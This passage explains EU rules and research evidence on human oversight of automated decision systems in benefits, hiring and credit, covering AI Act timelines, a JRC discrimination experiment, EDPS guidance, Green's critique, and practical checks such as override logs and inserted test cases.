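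Most of these duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main rules for high-risk systems shortly before they were due to start.

| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| GDPR: limits on automated decisions and information about their logic | May 2018 |
| AI Act, Article 4: measures to improve staff's understanding of AI | February 2025, in weaker form since July 2026 |
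| AI Act, Article 86: explanation of individual decisions | August 2026, but with uncertain effect |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26: oversight of systems for benefits, credit, hiring and similar uses | 2 December 2027 |
| The same articles, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| The same articles, for public authorities' older systems | 2 August 2030 |

A system counts as "older" if it was in use before the high-risk rules began to apply and its design has not changed significantly since. A benefits office that installs a model in November 2027 could therefore run it without meeting Article 14 until August 2030.

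Article 86's right to an explanation has formally applied since 2 August 2026, because the amendment did not change its starting date. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the provisions that define them do not apply until December 2027. Someone who wants an explanation in December 2026 has a stronger claim under the GDPR, provided that the decision counts as automated.

The delay is partly because the technical standards for complying with the Act are late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared by October 2026. The postponement gives regulators time to write more useful rules on oversight, based on existing evidence.

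### Professionals with a discriminatory adviser

The European Commission's research service, the Joint Research Centre, tested whether human overseers prevent discrimination. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany in 2023 for the study, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*.

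To get applicants whose performance they knew, the researchers had 528 members of the public add up numbers for five minutes, as a stand-in for work, and play a game in which they could return borrowed money or keep it, as a stand-in for repaying a loan. They then trained models to predict the results. The "generic" models used gender and nationality along with age, education, income and an interview score, while the "fair" models left out gender and nationality.

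Each professional chose between two applicants 12 times. About a third worked alone, a third had grades from a fair model and a third had grades from a generic one. Each grade came with a clear explanation that marked every characteristic with pluses or minuses, so a generic model might show two pluses for "male" and two minuses for "female". The researchers warned the generic group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate, and the professionals were completely free to ignore its advice. The Dutch officials, by contrast, reportedly did not know why an application had scored highly.

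Professionals working without a model somewhat favoured women and Germans. With a fair model, they no longer favoured women but still favoured Germans. With a generic model, they discriminated against women and Italians. They were no more likely to follow a fair model than a discriminatory one.

The professionals did not follow either kind of model closely. Even when a model clearly favoured one applicant, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as algorithm aversion, the tendency to ignore a model's advice, rather than automation bias. The generic models strongly favoured men, so they would probably have discriminated more had they decided alone. The experiment is good evidence that oversight did not prevent discrimination, but it does not show that oversight made no difference.

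Financial incentives may have influenced the professionals' decisions. They earned more if a chosen applicant performed well, and most would have earned more by consistently following either kind of model than they did from their own choices. Someone who suspected that gender helped to predict performance had a financial reason to use it. Employers create similar incentives. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, the professionals put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They also wanted feedback on how their decisions had turned out and clearer guidance on when to override a model. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's summary of the study, recommends both, as well as continuous monitoring of the results for bias.

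The tasks were artificial, and nobody lost a real job or loan. But the explanation could hardly have been clearer, since people read on the screen that a woman's grade was lower because she was a woman. If such a clear explanation does not stop a model from shifting people's choices, Article 14's requirement that overseers can interpret the output will not be enough. An employer could instead leave gender out of the model, which worked better here than asking people to correct for it, although the persistent preference for Germans shows that this approach has limits too.

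### What rules on oversight take for granted

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) checks how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) describes a dozen common assumptions about oversight that are often false. Two examples are that automation does not influence the people who supervise it, and that a decision is not automated if a person makes it.

Several of its examples come from public administration. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used a model that sorted unemployed people into three groups, each with a different level of support. Advisers could change the classification, but they had too much work, too little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes. Australia's Robodebt scheme compared tax records with what benefit recipients had reported and sent out debt notices. Staff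 were supposed to check the notices, but they were rewarded for meeting targets for the number issued, and many notices went out without a proper review.

In both countries, an official had the formal power to correct the system but good reasons not to use it. These failures differ from automation bias in the laboratory. A Polish adviser might have seen that a classification was wrong and left it alone because of the manager. Better explanations or training in psychology would not have helped that adviser.

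The EDPS is also sceptical that explanations improve oversight. They tend to clarify how a system handles routine cases, while reviewers most need help with unusual ones, and a coherent explanation can make a flawed model look legitimate. The EDPS still recommends explainable systems, but as one measure among several. It advises organisations whose staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations to treat the system as if it were deciding by itself. This appears consistent with the SCHUFA judgment, although the EDPS presents it as practical advice, not as an interpretation of the law.

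The examples show how oversight can fail but not how often, because they come mostly from well-known failures. A welfare office where officials corrected most of the system's mistakes probably wouldn't make the news.

### Whether oversight rules make bad systems acceptable

Some critics think that rules on human oversight can cause harm even when everyone follows them. Green (2021) examined 41 laws, proposals and guidelines from around the world in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by software, 14 emphasised human discretion and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that people mostly cannot provide the protection these policies promise, and that the promise makes it easier to adopt systems that should face more scrutiny and lets vendors and agencies blame junior staff.

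In 2016 Wisconsin's supreme court allowed judges to use a commercial risk score in sentencing. It acknowledged that the score was imperfect but relied on judges to use their discretion. Green cites research from several parts of the United States in which judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, and treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. If those findings apply more widely, the discretion the court relied on may have made matters worse.

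Allegheny County also defended its model by pointing to its staff's discretion. The defence was better founded in this case, and Green acknowledges that staff overrode many of the model's errors. But the county introduced the model in 2016, before anyone could have known how screeners would respond to wrong scores. Under Green's proposal, an agency would have to publish a written case for using a model, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and get approval after public review before using it.

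Such a procedure might well have stopped the Dutch tax authority from using nationality, because that use would have been hard to defend in public. It would have done less about the all-or-nothing repayments, because they rested on a law that parliament had passed. Green's claim that oversight legitimises bad systems is also harder to test than the claim that people oversee them badly. The evidence for it is mainly what courts and agencies have said in defence of their models. To prove it, we would need to know which systems they would have rejected without the promise of human review.

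The main reply is that review has purposes other than accuracy. A reviewer can hear facts that are missing from the data, such as a parent's explanation for a lost receipt. Review also means that someone has to give reasons for the decision and answer for it. Green accepts part of this, citing the argument that decisions involving ethics and context require human judgement if people are to be treated as individuals. Green does not want governments to abandon human involvement. A reviewer no more accurate than the model could still be worth having if people could challenge the reviewer's decision.

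This reply is strongest when the reviewer hears from the person affected and can change the result. It does little to justify having an official confirm hundreds of scores a week without speaking to anyone. Even a good appeal process helps only the people who use it, and Green points out that many lack the knowledge or means to ask for an appeal. The Dutch parents who did go to court often lost, because for years the judges applied the same harsh rule as the tax authority.

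The wrong person can also get the blame. If a manager gives an adviser too little time and discourages changes to the system's classifications, blaming the adviser for a wrong one protects the manager. The EDPS warns against using overseers as scapegoats and recommends also investigating the system's design and the workload.

### What makes review meaningful

European data protection authorities have said since 2018 that oversight must be more than "a token gesture", and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. A job description can easily grant formal authority, but the Polish example suggests also checking what happened to the last few reviewers who used it.

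Before managers buy a model, they can calculate how much time officials will have for each review. If the model flags 2,000 applications a month and five officials each have 160 working hours to review them, each application gets 24 minutes. That may be enough to check a date of birth, but not to request documents, read them and call the family. If each review needs two hours, the office would have to hire 20 more officials or flag only 400 applications a month.

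The EDPS recommends training reviewers with real examples of the system's mistakes, because seeing failures can reduce automation bias. Reviewers should also learn which kind of error does more harm. A benefits official might reasonably need stronger evidence to stop a family's income than to approve a doubtful claim. The Allegheny screeners' experience of working without the model may have trained them better than any course, but new staff can gain that experience only if the agency has them handle some cases without a score.

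Britain's data protection regulator advises organisations to record how often, and why, reviewers accept or reject a model's output. If reviewers routinely agree with the model and cannot show that they really assessed the cases, the regulator may treat the decisions as solely automated. The EDPS suggests that, where time allows, reviewers record their own judgement before they see the model's output, which leaves a record of how often they changed their minds after seeing it. The AI Act will require organisations to keep the logs that high-risk systems generate automatically, but that duty has been postponed to December 2027.

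A log of overrides is hard to interpret without knowing which overrides were right. An audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that estimates the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendation 95% of the time. If such a system were wrong in 50 of 1,000 cases, an excellent officer would override exactly those 50. An officer who overrode 50 cases at random would have the same 95% agreement rate, but would correct only two or three mistakes and introduce 47 or 48 new ones.

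Airport security has a method that separates the two. Software called Threat Image Projection occasionally inserts a fictional weapon or bomb into the X-ray images that screeners check, then tells them whether they caught it. A benefits office could do the same with invented applications with misleading scores, as Anthropic did with dangerous commands when it compared people with auto mode. Some scores would need to be too high and others too low, because the Allegheny screeners handled the two kinds of error so differently. The office would also have to ensure that no invented case led to a real decision.

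Real faults can provide the same information if the agency keeps the right records. De-Arteaga and colleagues could study how screeners responded to wrong scores only because Allegheny County had stored the score each screener saw along with the decision, and was open about the fault. The researchers could not have recreated those scores afterwards.
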